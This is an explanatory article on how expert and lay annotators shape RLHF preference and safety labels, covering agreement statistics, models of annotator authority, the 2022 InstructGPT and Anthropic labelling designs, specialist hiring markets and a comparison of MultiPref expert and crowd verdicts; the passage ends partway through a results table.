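# Expert and lay annotators in human feedback: who defines the labels that models are trained on

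## How a person's judgment becomes a training label

A large language model produces text by predicting which words are likely to come next, based on patterns in a very large body of existing writing. A model trained only to predict reproduces whatever that writing contained, including errors and abuse, so developers train it further on people's judgments of its answers. In the dominant method, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare or grade answers, and developers adjust the model to produce more of the kind those people approved. A person who judges answers is called an annotator, or rater, and the judgment they record is a label. Developers also use labels to build the filters that screen a model's answers and the tests that score them.

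Many annotators are lay people without professional training in the subject, either crowdworkers or generalists who work for a labelling vendor. Others are domain experts, such as psychiatrists or programmers, whom a developer pays for their knowledge. In *Whose Gold?*, Jha (2026) treats the choice between these pools as a hiring decision that every preference benchmark depends on, and complains that researchers usually leave it to an appendix.

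### One answer, start to finish

*Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026) divides RLHF into four steps. First, people rank a language model's outputs. Second, the developer combines the rankings if there are several. Third, a reward model learns from the result how to score any output. Finally, reinforcement learning trains the language model to produce outputs that score higher.

A woman tells a model that she has slept badly all week and took an allergy tablet at dinner. She asks whether she can take two of her prescription sleeping pills tonight instead of one. The model writes two answers. Answer A explains in a friendly tone what a double dose usually does and leaves the decision to her. Answer B tells her to keep to one pill until she has spoken to a pharmacist. An annotator reads both next to a guideline, the written instructions on what a label means and how to decide hard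 cases. The annotator has to choose the answer that is "more helpful, without being harmful", and picks A. Two more annotators see the same pair, and one picks A and the other B. The developer's software applies majority rule and stores the prompt, the two answers and the verdict that A is better.

The stored record does not show that the vote was two to one, who voted, or why the third rater preferred B. Some developers keep the individual votes, but others don't. For example, HelpSteer2, a public dataset that Jha tried to use, contains only combined scores, so its users can't tell what score each annotator gave.

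Next the developer trains the reward model on many thousands of such records, so that the preferred answer in each pair tends to get the higher score. The language model then writes new answers, the reward model scores them, and training makes the high-scoring kinds more frequent. The first annotator's choice thus slightly pushes the language model toward answers like A on questions about pills and doses that no annotator saw. Direct preference optimisation (DPO), a popular alternative, skips the reward model and trains the language model directly on the stored pairs.

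The developer could also have asked the annotators whether answer A is unsafe, yes or no. With enough of these labels, a developer can train a safety classifier, a model that sorts text into safe and unsafe. The developer can use it to block answers it classifies as unsafe before they reach the user, without changing the language model, or to clean the data for the next round of training.

### "Better" and "unsafe" are different kinds of label

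A preference label records a person's judgment that one answer is better than another. A category label records whether a single answer belongs to a named class, such as "unsafe" or "accurate". Nobody can tell from a preference label whether the preferred answer was any good, since both answers might be dangerous. Two unsafe answers get the same category label even if one is far worse.

Different products need different kinds of label. According to *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (Jafari, Rust and colleagues, 2026), reward models and DPO learn from preference comparisons, safety classifiers such as Llama Guard learn from labels that separate safe from unsafe content, and evaluation benchmarks treat human ratings as the truth against which they score models. Benchmarks use either preference comparisons or safety labels. MultiPref, the dataset at the centre of Jha's paper,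 holds 10,461 comparisons between answers from six models. Two crowdworkers and two screened experts judged each pair on a five-point preference scale. BeaverTails, a widely used safety dataset, holds prompts and answers labelled as safe or unsafe and by harm category.

A rubric, which falls between the two, is a list of criteria that the rater scores one by one. Jafari and colleagues had psychiatrists grade each answer from 1 to 5 on eight criteria, among them empathy, correctness and the severity of potential harm. A rubric takes longer to fill in, but it separates qualities that a single choice between two answers combines. This matters because pairwise comparison tends to favour assertive or rhetorically striking answers, according to evidence cited in *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck*, a 2025 paper on variation in human labels.

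Category labels carry their own risk of error because the rater has to know what the category applies to. Oesterling, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability*, point out that many safety datasets show the annotator a user's prompt and a model's answer but provide a single label for the two. Some annotators may judge the whole exchange even when instructed to judge only the answer. A rater who marks answer B "unsafe", for example, may have been labelling the woman's question, which is worrying, although the answer is not.

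### Who decides what

The guideline author, typically a researcher or a policy employee at the developer, decides what a label means, or decides to leave that open. Coyne quotes two published cases from 2022. The OpenAI researchers behind InstructGPT wrote the labelling instructions and answered questions about edge cases in a shared chat room, so that by their own account the model was aligned to their preferences. An Anthropic team mostly let its crowdworkers interpret "helpful" and "harmless" as they saw fit. (Coyne goes on to distinguish three roles an annotator can have: extending the designers' judgment, supplying evidence, or exercising authority on behalf of the public.)

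A lay annotator decides little beyond how to label the case on the screen. If the guideline offers "safe" and "unsafe", an annotator who thinks the question makes no sense still has to choose one, unless the form has a field for doubt. A quality reviewer then checks a sample of the labels, compares them with one another or with a set of trusted labels, and decides which labels to discard and which annotators to drop.

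Two other kinds of people may rate answers, and reports call both "experts". A domain expert can judge whether a claim about a drug is true, and a safety specialist, who writes or enforces content policy, can judge whether an answer breaks a rule. They can disagree about answer A without either being wrong in their own field. A pharmacist may know that the dose is harmless and mark the answer safe, while a safety specialist marks it unsafe because the policy forbids advice on changing a prescription, whatever the dose. Readers therefore need to know the experts' field, which the phrase "expert-labelled" leaves out.

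*Data Annotation as Measurement* (Harvey, Koenecke and Kizilcec, 2026) reports interviews with ten researchers who had worked on annotation projects. All ten named the choice of annotator population as a decision they had to make, by far the biggest one in managing annotators. Most regarded human experts as the gold standard but could not afford to use them regularly. The sample was small, entirely North American, and included no full-time crowdworkers, but the budget problem the researchers describe explains why lay labels are so common even where nobody thinks they are ideal.

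### Measuring agreement

Once two people have labelled the same answers, the simplest check is raw agreement, the share of answers to which they gave the same label. Raw agreement flatters raters when one label is rare. Suppose two raters each mark 10 of 100 answers unsafe, and that they coincide on 5:

| | Second rater: unsafe | Second rater: safe |
| --- | --- | --- |
| First rater: unsafe | 5 | 5 |
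| First rater: safe | 5 | 85 |

The two annotators agreed on 90 of the 100 answers, so raw agreement is 90%. But neither flagged 85 of those 90. Of the 15 answers that at least one of them flagged, both flagged five, or a third.

Cohen's kappa corrects for this. James (2026), in *Counting on Consensus*, gives the formula:

κ = (Pₒ − Pₑ) / (1 − Pₑ)

Pₒ is the observed agreement and Pₑ is the agreement expected by chance alone. *Beyond kappa* calculates Pₑ for two categories by multiplying the two raters' shares for each label and adding the products. Both raters use "unsafe" 10% of the time and "safe" 90% of the time, so Pₑ is 0.1 × 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.9, or 0.82. Kappa is then (0.90 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82), about 0.44, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance.

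The same 90% would give a kappa of 0.80 if each rater had marked half the answers unsafe, so raw agreement and kappa are hard to compare across datasets. In *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?* (2026), a study of hate speech on TikTok, a domain expert relabelled 120 items without seeing the crowd's labels and matched the crowd majority on 88.3% of them. That is slightly less than in the invented example, but kappa was still 0.73 because the labels were more evenly split.

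Kappa stops being informative when one rater gives every item the same label. If one rater marks all 100 items safe and the other marks 95 of them safe, observed agreement and chance agreement are both 95%, so kappa is zero. *Move Fast and Mend Things* (2026) reports kappas of 0.000 despite high raw agreement in subsets where one annotator never varied the label. Safety data are often this skewed, so *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026) gives raw agreement next to the corrected figures.

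Kappa measures agreement between two raters using unordered categories. Krippendorff's alpha works with any number of raters and with missing labels, and it can treat ratings of 1 and 5 as a larger disagreement than ratings of 4 and 5. It is defined as α = 1 − Dₒ/Dₑ, where Dₒ is the observed disagreement and Dₑ is the disagreement expected by chance. For the table above, alpha is about 0.45, close to kappa.

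A uniform difference in strictness lowers alpha, which can be negative even when two raters rank the answers identically. Suppose one rater spreads her scores evenly over 3, 4 and 5, and another gives every answer exactly two points less. Their squared difference on each answer is 4, while two scores drawn at random from the combined set have an average squared difference of about 3.3, so alpha is about −0.2.

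Something similar happened with the three psychiatrists in the study by Jafari and colleagues. When they rated whether a chatbot made its own limits clear, one scored 332 of 360 answers as 2, while another used 3, 4 and 5, and alpha was −0.203. The paper describes this as some raters scoring low where another scored high, which fits a difference in strictness at least as well as a reversed ranking.

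The intraclass correlation (ICC) suits numerical scores. It is the share of the variation in scores that comes from real differences between the items rather than from differences between raters or random error. Some versions ignore a constant gap between raters, while others count it as disagreement. The strict and lenient raters above would get 1.0 on a version that measures only consistency and 0.25 on one that measures whether their scores match.

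Every version of the ICC falls when the items hardly differ. If the quality of a set of answers has a variance of 1.0 and the raters' inconsistency adds 0.25, the ICC is 1.0/1.25, or 0.8. If the developer then removes the bad answers and the variance in quality shrinks to 0.1, the same raters, with the same inconsistency, get an ICC of 0.1/0.35, or 0.29. The effect also appears in medical research. *Variability of multidimensional diffusion–relaxation MRI estimates in the human brain* mentions that recruiting participants who differ more in age can raise an ICC. A low ICC on the polished answers of a current model may therefore reflect the similarity of the answers as well as the raters' inconsistency.

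Conventional cut-offs don't solve these problems, because they differ between papers. An ICC of 0.45 counts as fair on the scale Jafari and colleagues use, but as poor on the one used in the brain-imaging paper.

### Agreement is not correctness

All these coefficients measure reliability (whether a second measurement gives the same result), not validity (whether the label measures what it names). Raters can agree perfectly and still be wrong, for instance if they all misread the same vague sentence in the guideline. Harvey and colleagues, who reviewed 132 publications on annotation quality, found that annotation teams still rely on agreement as their main sign of quality. Agreement is easy to calculate, and their interviewees felt that outsiders demand it.

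Teams sometimes accept less valid labels to make them more reliable. One of those interviewees was coding trial transcripts for gender stereotypes, and the coders could not agree whether to count a repeated remark in one exchange once or three times. The team decided to code longer passages, which it expected to improve agreement. But this meant losing the count of repetitions, and a remark probably affects a jury more when they hear it five times than when they hear it once.

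In *Reproducibility is not construct validity* (2026), a language model annotated the same texts in five separate runs, with intraclass correlations (ICCs) of at least 0.994. The paper warns that this shows only that the model was consistent with itself, not that its labels were valid.

According to *Observer agreement paradoxes in 2x2 tables*, medical statisticians often speak of "reliability" when they compare one rater with another and of "validity" when they compare a rater with a gold standard. This distinction works when the gold standard is a biopsy, but the gold label for a chatbot's answer, the one the developer treats as correct, is usually another person's opinion.

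Researchers also rarely check whether the same person gives the same label twice. Harvey and colleagues cite a count in which only 56 of more than 80,000 computational linguistics papers reported this form of reliability. It matters because some recorded preferences may not be real preferences. In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue that people often produce a response on the spot without holding any opinion. When they removed the most inconsistent annotators from their data, the majority verdict on harm flipped for 18.6% of prompts.

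### Three readings of a difference

Suppose a hundred lay raters and a hundred pharmacists label answer A, and most of the lay raters mark it safe while most of the pharmacists mark it unsafe. This disagreement is systematic, meaning that it runs in one direction and that another thousand labels from either group would not remove it. It has at least three possible explanations.

The pharmacists and the lay raters might disagree because one group made an error. The lay raters may have overlooked the allergy tablet, which may add to the effect of the pills, and would change their label if somebody told them. Or the pharmacists may have labelled the question instead of the answer. The two groups might also be using different definitions. The guideline doesn't specify whether "unsafe" covers an answer that is accurate but might lead someone to harm herself, so the pharmacists may have assumed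 that it does and the lay raters that it doesn't. Finally, the groups might hold different values. They could all have noticed the tablet and read the guideline the same way, and still disagree about whether an adult should get a straight answer about her own medicine.

Oesterling and colleagues draw nearly the same distinction, under the names operational failure, policy ambiguity and value pluralism. Their remedies are training and quality control for the first, a clearer policy for the second, and, for the third, deliberation about whose view should count. A majority vote treats all three the same way. Harvey and colleagues add a case that fits none of the three, where the text doesn't contain enough information to decide. The woman's message is an example, because nobody can tell from it how strong her pills are.

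Label counts alone can't distinguish these cases. Raters can label the same items again after some weeks, which helps to distinguish careless labels from firmly held judgments. The developer can also rewrite the guideline and see whether the pools' labels converge. Asking raters for their reasons is expensive, and Oesterling and colleagues doubt that people report their reasons accurately. They instead fit a simple model to each annotator's past labels to see which features of a text lead that person to mark it unsafe. In practice, managers often skip these checks. Harvey and colleagues describe a 2025 study in which annotation managers treated widespread low agreement as error, rejected the work and declined to pay for it, although disagreement on that scale more likely pointed to unclear instructions or undecidable items.

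The distinction between definition and value is the hardest to maintain, as Oesterling and colleagues admit. If the developer amends the guideline to say that any answer about exceeding a prescribed dose is unsafe, the two pools of raters will probably start to agree. But the developer will have overruled the lay raters who thought the woman should get a direct answer, without changing their minds.

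## Who defines the categories and who is hired to apply them

The developer in the last example ended a dispute by changing the guideline, and overruled the lay raters who disagreed. It was entitled to do that if it had hired them to apply its own policy, but if it had asked them as a sample of the public, it discarded the opinions it was trying to collect. The developer therefore needs to know why it is asking annotators, and Coyne distinguishes three possible reasons.

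### Three reasons to ask an annotator

In the extension model, the designers know what they want but can't judge every answer themselves, so annotators judge as the designers would. The designers can correct any label they think is wrong.

On the evidence model, annotators tell the designers something they don't already know, so ignoring the annotators would be irrational. The evidence can be about a fact, such as whether a double dose is dangerous after an allergy tablet, or about what a community thinks, such as whether most people would find answer A irresponsible.

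On the authority model, the annotators' verdict binds the designers because of who the annotators are, whether or not they are likely to be right. Coyne doubts that a single annotator could ever have this authority, but a group could if it is a random or representative sample of the population and the developer has agreed to be bound by its verdict. He calls such a group a "mini-legislature".

Each model has consequences for the design of the project:

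| Why the developer asks | Whom to hire | What to ask | How to check the labels | How to combine them |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Extension | People who judge as the designers do | "Which answer best fits company policy?" | Designers' gold labels; agreement between raters | A single verdict per item |
| Evidence about facts | People with knowledge of the subject | "Given what you know, is this true?" | Agreement between raters | Usually a single verdict |
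| Evidence about a community's views | A representative sample, or people who know the community well | "Would most people find this offensive?" | Neither gold labels nor agreement | The share of raters on each side |
| Authority | A random, representative sample | "Should the system be able to produce this?" | Neither gold labels nor agreement | Whatever is fair; majority rule is a starting point |

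Agreement among annotators is a sensible check when a question has one right answer. If the annotators represent a divided public, their disagreement is part of the result. When 60% of a community finds an answer offensive, a majority vote labels it offensive and omits the view of the other 40%.

Coyne defends a single verdict on questions of fact by reasoning from Condorcet's jury theorem. Under the theorem, a larger majority is more reliable if raters judge independently and each is more likely to be right than wrong. Lay raters who overlook the allergy tablet are more likely to be wrong than right, so adding more of their votes makes the verdict less reliable.

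He also recommends a model for several kinds of task. He recommends extension for questions of style, because a company may decide for itself how its product sounds. For offensiveness he recommends evidence about community standards, for the accuracy of advice on a dose, evidence about facts, and for whether a model should take a stance on a political controversy, authority. Since "helpful" and "harmless" each combine several such questions, he wants developers to split them up and collect labels for each part. For answer A, that would mean asking pharmacists what two pills do and asking somebody else whether the woman should get a direct answer. He concedes that this leaves open how to weigh the two results.

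He assigns dosage questions to the evidence model partly because designers know no more about them than annotators do. This reason is weaker than the recommendation it supports, because lay annotators know no more than designers either. It only holds if the developer hires annotators who know about drugs.

### Which mixtures fail

Coyne argues that authority and extension are inconsistent. If annotators' verdicts count because they independently represent the public, designers undermine those verdicts by hiring annotators who agree with them or overriding those who don't. This follows for a single judgment but not for a whole product, because designers can decide some questions themselves and bind themselves to a panel's verdict on others. Coyne's own comparison with government allows for this, since a government can create an independent agency, choose its remit, and then stay out of its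 decisions.

His advice against gold labels under the authority model also seems too strong. Even a representative panel will contain people who click at random. A developer can catch them without testing their opinions by including a few items with obvious answers, such as a reply in the wrong language.

Extension and evidence usually conflict too, on his account, because annotators would have to match both what the designers believe and what is true. He makes an exception for designers who want their model to track the facts, or the community's views, rather than their own opinions. That exception probably covers most factual labelling, since few developers want a model to repeat their own mistakes about drug doses. But developers can still introduce those mistakes if they check annotators against their own labels on subjects they don't know. If a safety team scores pharmacists against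 gold labels it wrote itself, it will drop the pharmacists who correctly disagree with its errors.

Coyne finds a mixture of authority and evidence the most plausible, and compares it to a jury, whose verdict people accept both because it tends to be right and because the jurors were drawn at random. Hiring for both is difficult because judging facts requires experts, and a representative random sample of a hundred adults may not include a single pharmacist. A developer could have pharmacists write down what the double dose does, then give that information to the panel before it decides. This is closer to how a court uses expert witnesses than to common annotation practice.

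### Two designs from 2022

Two early projects, both now history, gave annotators very different roles. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, describe how OpenAI hired about 40 contractors to train InstructGPT, through the freelancing platform Upwork and the labelling vendor Scale AI. Candidates took a test with four parts:

- They flagged sensitive text, such as toxic, sexual or political content, and the researchers compared the flags with their own.
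- They ranked several model answers to the same prompt, again for comparison with the researchers' rankings.
- They wrote replies to delicate prompts, which the researchers graded from 1 to 7.
- They named the topics and cultural groups for which they felt able to recognise sensitive speech. OpenAI could not legally hire by demographic group, so it asked this instead.

The researchers used soft cut-offs of 75% agreement on flagging and on ranking, and a score of 6 out of 7 for the written replies. They made the final choice subjectively.

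Coyne classifies this as extension, which fits the comparisons with the researchers' own labels. He also calls it a minor case of self-defeat, meaning that parts of the pipeline work against one another, because the question about cultural groups suggests that the researchers wanted evidence. But the stated aim was to find labelers sensitive to the preferences of different groups, which seems to fit the exception he makes for designers who want to track other people's views.

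The model was aligned to the preferences of several groups. Ouyang and colleagues list the labelers first, then themselves, and then the customers whose prompts made up much of the data.

Changing the guidelines could reverse a label even if the same contractor applied them. Contractors had to put helpfulness to the user first when producing training data, but in the final evaluation they had to put truthfulness and harmlessness first in most cases. They could still prefer a much more helpful answer that was only slightly less truthful or harmless, except in high-stakes domains such as medical advice. The same contractor would probably have chosen answer A about sleeping pills for the training data and answer B in the evaluation.

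OpenAI's researchers also stopped asking whether an answer was "potentially harmful", because labelers had to speculate too much about how somebody would use the text. They replaced the question with narrower ones, such as whether the answer denigrated a protected class or contained violent content. They generally told labelers to skip items for which they lacked expertise. This avoids uninformed labels, but the dataset probably contains too few questions on which an expert would have made a difference.

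*Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022) left the meaning of "helpful" and "harmless" largely to its crowdworkers. Anthropic recruited US-based workers on MTurk, Amazon's marketplace for small online tasks. From the most prolific, roughly 20 people who had produced about 80% of the data, it selected those who wrote sophisticated and varied conversations. The researchers guessed that people who wrote well would also judge well, and writing was easier to check than labels. They did not filter workers on agreement, and later found that workers and researchers agreed only about 63% of the time.

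The researchers hoped that varied data and the "wisdom of the crowd" would be as useful as a smaller, more carefully checked dataset. Coyne therefore classifies the project under the evidence model, but it is hard to say what the labels were evidence of. Each worker chose between two answers in her own conversation, so only one person judged each pair, and the whole group was only twenty people. The researchers told workers that "lying isn't helpful" but did not expect much fact-checking, and workers often preferred answers with links that didn't work. The labels are reasonable evidence of what a fluent American crowdworker likes in a conversation, but they are weak evidence of accuracy and were not a sample of public opinion.

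Coyne argues that this project, too, defeated its own purpose, because the team discussed hard cases with workers in a Slack channel and so mixed its own judgments with theirs. The team, however, says it used the channel to make sure that pay was fair and to let workers report problems. The labelling task shows the designers' influence more clearly. To collect data on harmlessness, the team had workers provoke the model and then pick the *more* harmful of two answers. These labels showed what the model should avoid, but not what a thoughtful reply to a dangerous request would look like. The researchers later recommended that other teams have workers choose the better answer instead.

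### What screening does to agreement

OpenAI's approach to hiring became common. *RLHF Deciphered* (2024), a survey of the field, lists agreement with other labelers and agreement with experts as two standard criteria for screening labelers. Screening by either criterion raises the agreement that a project can later report.

Suppose that half of all candidates match the researchers on 85% of yes-or-no labels and the other half on 60%, and that their disagreements with the researchers are independent. Two randomly chosen candidates will agree on about 60% of items. If the researchers keep only the better-matching half, agreement between two of the remaining candidates rises to about 75%, even though nobody has changed a label and the guideline is no clearer.

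Some people also pass a short screening test by luck. A candidate who agrees with the researchers 70% of the time has about a 40% chance of matching them on at least 15 of 20 items. If she does, her score will overstate how often she agrees with them in later work.

The InstructGPT results don't fit this argument well. OpenAI hired a second group from the same vendors without giving them the screening test, and they agreed with one another slightly more often than the screened group did (77% against 73%). The test may have favoured people who were alert to different kinds of offence, or the two groups may have labelled items of different difficulty. An unscreened pool may also share its own definition, so that its members agree with one another whether or not they agree with the researchers. Screening against the researchers' labels selects people who agree with the researchers, but it tends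 to raise agreement between raters only when they differ from those labels in unrelated ways.

### Definitions move into documents

Both 2022 projects relied heavily on what individual raters thought a good answer was. Developers have since put more of the definition in writing. In *Constitutional AI* (2022), Anthropic's researchers trained their initial models on human labels for helpfulness only. For harmlessness, as Coyne describes the method, a language model judged answers against principles written by people. Choosing the principles is extension. He thinks the model's application of them may count as evidence or authority, since it draws on a vast bank of human writing. Evidence is plausible, but authority isn't, at least by his own test, because nobody chose the writers as a representative sample. Collective Constitutional AI, a later variation, meets the test better because an outside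 group chosen to be representative picks the principles.

OpenAI publishes a Model Spec that sets out how its models should behave, and Anthropic publishes a constitution for its model Claude. Oesterling and colleagues cite both as documents in which developers define harmful output, but point out how much such documents can leave undecided. A ban on "offensive language" doesn't settle whether a model may quote a slur in a history lesson. Someone applying a principle that the model should encourage "a sense of brotherhood" has to decide whose idea of brotherhood counts.

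For mental health, OpenAI has written more detailed definitions and involved clinicians. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025), published that October, describes guides that the company calls taxonomies. They explain how to recognise sensitive conversations and what good and bad responses to them look like. They cover psychosis and mania, suicide and self-harm, and emotional reliance on the chatbot. The company follows five steps:

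1. It maps the possible harms.
2. It begins to measure them, using tests, real conversations and user research.
3. Outside experts in mental health and safety review its definitions and policies.
4. It retrains the model and changes the product.
5. It measures again and revises where necessary.

More than 170 clinicians, from a network of nearly 300 physicians and psychologists, helped OpenAI. They wrote ideal responses, analysed or rated the model's responses, or gave general advice, but OpenAI doesn't report how many did each. The breakdown matters because a psychiatrist who writes an ideal response helps to define what counts as good, whereas one who rates responses may only be applying an existing definition. The experts also reviewed categories that the company had already drawn up. OpenAI says in its announcement that clinicians validated the areas of focus, but it gives no example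 of a definition that they rejected or changed.

In Coyne's terms, the clinicians supplied evidence but the company made the decision. He warns of what he calls misattribution, where a developer advertises the judgment of experts or the public but keeps control, so that responsibility for harm appears to shift away from the developer. The headline figure of 170 experts could suggest that the experts were in control. The text below it is worded more carefully, and refers throughout to desired behaviour under "our taxonomies".

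The choice of definition also affects the results. OpenAI estimates that its update reduced responses that fall short of the taxonomies by 65% to 80%, which is progress by the company's own standard. Separately, psychiatrists and psychologists reviewed more than 1,800 responses and found 39% to 52% fewer undesired ones than from the older model GPT-4o. The two results use different conversations and different baseline models, so the gap between them doesn't show that the clinicians were stricter. Theirs is the more persuasive result if they used their own clinical judgment, but the announcement doesn't specify whether they did or whether they applied the taxonomies. (They agreed with one another 71% to 77% of the time.)

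### The policy in the rater's head

An annotator may apply a different policy from the one they were given, however detailed it is. Oesterling and colleagues at Harvard and Apple designed models of individual annotators to reveal the policy each one actually applies.

The language model GPT-4o first listed every word and phrase relevant to safety in the BeaverTails dataset. Merging duplicates and grouping similar items left 483 concepts, such as "ammunition". An embedding model, which represents texts with similar meanings as similar sets of numbers, then marked the concepts present in each text, about ten on average. The concepts record only what a text mentions, and the annotator judges whether the mention is harmful.

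The annotator models come in two versions. In one, every concept can only add to the evidence that a text is unsafe:

P(unsafe) = 1 / (1 + e^−(b + w₁c₁ + w₂c₂ + … + w₄₈₃c₄₈₃)), with every w ≥ 0

Here c is 1 if the concept is present and 0 if not, w is the weight this annotator seems to give it, and b is a starting value, normally negative, so that a text with no worrying concepts counts as safe. In the other version, the model is a list of rules, each a combination of concepts, and a text is unsafe if any rule applies. To compare two annotators, the team lists the concepts or rules that one has and the other lacks.

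To test the method, the researchers had GPT-4o label texts in the role of "Alice", who treats weapons as safe, and in the role of "Bob", who treats drugs as safe. As expected, the concepts unique to Alice's model all concerned drugs, and those unique to Bob's all concerned weapons. But these differences were large and deliberate, and the method is less exact on ordinary labels. The fitted policy's accuracy on labels from language models is more than 80% according to the abstract, but it ranges from 71% to 83% in the paper's own results for five such models.

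The team then turned to human annotators in DICES, a dataset of 350 chatbot conversations, each rated by the same number of people, 123. DICES also has gold labels from safety experts. The researchers fitted a list of rules to each person's labels and another to the experts', and looked at the differences. They found examples of all three of their sources of disagreement:

- **Operational failure.** Some annotators did judge the whole exchange, and marked safe replies unsafe because the user had been offensive.
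- **Policy ambiguity.** Some marked a reply unsafe because the chatbot changed the subject instead of refusing or objecting. Others did so because it asked a friendly follow-up question about a harmful topic. The experts had labelled these replies safe, but the policy didn't clearly cover either case.
- **Value pluralism.** Millennial annotators objected when a chatbot responded kindly to a claim that the Earth is flat and then changed the subject, while older annotators were more likely to accept this. College-educated annotators marked a reply unsafe that seemed to recommend tea for a cough, and annotators with a high school education or less marked it safe.

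The fitted rules are useful, but the researchers themselves sorted them under these headings. A rule can show that an annotator marks changes of subject as unsafe, but not whether she misunderstood the task, thought the policy required an objection, or would insist on one whatever the policy said. Oesterling and colleagues accept that their method identifies what people disagree about but not why. The disagreement in the tea example could easily come from differences in medical knowledge, or in what people count as medical advice, rather than in values. The group examples also rest on particular conversations, and the researchers caution against using them to predict what any individual will think.

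They suggest that a developer could protect minorities by adding each group's distinctive rules to the majority's, so that the system flags anything that any group considers unsafe. But the added rules can only make the system flag more text. A group that thinks the chatbot should speak more freely, such as the lay raters who wanted the woman to get a straight answer about her pills, would have no way to express this in the combined policy.

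### Hiring specialists

Since 2025, AI companies have spent heavily on annotators with professional credentials. According to 凤凰网's *他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己* (2026), a Chinese-language feature about people who train AI, they did so because chatbots trained on general ratings had become good at sounding clever but weren't reliable enough to be of much use. Programming was an exception, because a computer can check whether code runs. No such test exists for a financial analysis or an advertisement, so companies began paying professionals to write down what counts as good work.

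Much of this hiring goes through intermediaries. The best known is Mercor, which three 19-year-olds founded as a recruitment platform in 2023. Investors valued it at $10 billion in 2025. According to Mint's *Job seekers find a new source of income*, Mercor took on more than 30,000 contractors that year, and its clients have included OpenAI and Anthropic. It was looking for astronomers, psychologists, investment bankers and comedians, among others, and a poet could earn up to $150 an hour.

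*Så mycket tjänar läkare och jurister på att träna AI*, a Swedish article on pay from Dagens PS, reports that Mercor advertises rates of $110 to $250 an hour for doctors and $60 to $150 for lawyers. The average AI trainer earns $31 an hour, according to figures Mercor compiled from job sites, and simple tasks pay $12 to $25. For the price of one doctor's label, a developer can therefore buy about three and a half to eight labels from average trainers, if both work at the same speed.

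These are mostly rates that recruiters advertise, and some workers receive far less. The same article cites a report by the Finnish broadcaster Yle that a company promised Swedish-speaking labellers at least €26 an hour, while workers described pay as low as €3. *The AI Training Rate Card*, the job board AITraining.jobs' own count of advertisements, found late-2026 offers in law, medicine and finance ranging from $24 an hour on one platform to $300 at Surge AI, though it is not a strong source.

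AI companies still use a mass workforce alongside specialists. Dagens PS, citing the magazine Fast Company, reports that Surge supplies OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and Meta and has hundreds of thousands of gig workers. The word "generalist" has also changed meaning. Mercor's *Generalist (Must own MacBook)*, an advertisement for work at $50 to $60 an hour, calls for current or recent master's studies, or a bachelor's degree from a "prestigious institution" and two to three years of experience. Someone with these qualifications is still a lay annotator when judging advice about sleeping pills, but may judge it quite differently from a 2022 crowdworker, so results from older pools of lay annotators may not apply to newer ones.

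Recruiters' selection methods don't establish that their experts judge well. Mercor claims to accept 1% to 2% of applicants, according to Bianet's *Humans in the machine*, a report on working conditions at such companies, but a low acceptance rate shows only that many people applied. Applicants first talk to an AI interviewer. Such interviewers assess the technical depth of answers, but also pacing, enunciation and filler words. Anthropic guessed in 2022 that good writers would make good raters, and it is just as uncertain whether fluent speakers do.

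Specialists now often help define the categories they apply. 凤凰网 describes a former journalist, under the pseudonym Katya, who joined several hundred people on a Mercor project. They invented questions that users might ask, wrote an ideal answer to each, and listed in detail the criteria that made it ideal. This gave them much more influence than a crowdworker has when choosing between two answers. Yet nobody told Katya whose model she was training or what it was for, and other workers later reviewed the results. The client cancelled the project within days.

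Her next contract was to rate conversations between a chatbot and its users, including whether the chatbot's tone was appropriate. Many of the users seemed to be people in Malaysia and Vietnam practising their English. Her career in journalism and marketing qualifies her to judge copy, but it may not help her judge what tone suits a learner in Hanoi. If the developer recorded her labels as an expert's, it would be applying her credentials to a task they don't cover.

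Clients also limit how much contractors can use the expertise they were hired for. A communications specialist told Bianet that her client drastically cut the time allowed for each task and withheld pay for work that ran over, while the project's workforce tripled. Contractors under those conditions have little reason to look anything up, and their labels may be closer to first impressions than to professional opinions. Mercor requires contractors to install time-tracking software, partly to stop them from having an AI do the critique for them. A spokeswoman told Mint that the company had caught some contractors doing this. Any AI-generated critiques the company misses enter the training data as expert opinions.

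## Comparing two answers: what experts and lay raters prefer

Developers who pay extra for experts assume that their labels will differ from lay annotators' labels. For preference labels, the most direct test of this assumption is *Whose Gold?*, an August 2026 preprint by Jha, an independent researcher. It compares the verdicts of the two crowdworkers and the two experts who judged each pair of answers in MultiPref.

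*ResponseRank* (Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues, 2025) describes the dataset in more detail. It has 5,323 prompts and 227 annotators, who marked one answer as clearly or slightly better or called a tie. They called a tie about 26% of the time. An "expert" is somebody with a graduate degree in the relevant domain. This definition suits some prompts better than others. One MultiPref user asked what Schrödinger's cat is, and a physicist is well placed to judge the answers. Another asked whether a gold or a silver necklace makes a better gift. Jha doesn't break the results down by subject, so any effect of expertise on technical questions is averaged with results on questions where nobody is an expert.

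### How often the pools disagree

The two experts who judged the same item disagreed 50.1% of the time. This is enough to refute MultiPref's assumption that annotators within a group don't vary. It also leaves about half the items with no expert majority without a tie-breaking rule.

To avoid such rules, Jha's main analysis uses only the 2,885 items on which the experts agreed with each other and so did the crowdworkers. The two pools gave different labels to 23.6% of these items. They picked opposite winners on 9.2% (about 265 items), and on the other 14.4% one pool called a tie and the other didn't.

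Jha calls 9.2% a floor, because items on which both pools are unanimous are probably easier than the rest. But Jha also tried several rules on all 10,461 items, and one of them gives a much lower figure:

| When a pool's two raters split | Labels differ | Winner reverses | Models that change rank |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Leave the item out | 23.6% | 9.2% | 0 of 6 |
| Call it a tie | 41.2% | 2.5% | 0 of 6 |
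| Prefer B, then a tie, then A | 36.6% | 9.4% | 0 of 6 |
| Prefer A, then a tie, then B | 49.8% | 16.8% | 4 of 6 |
| Prefer A, then B, then a tie | 44.9% | 29.8% | 0 of 6 |

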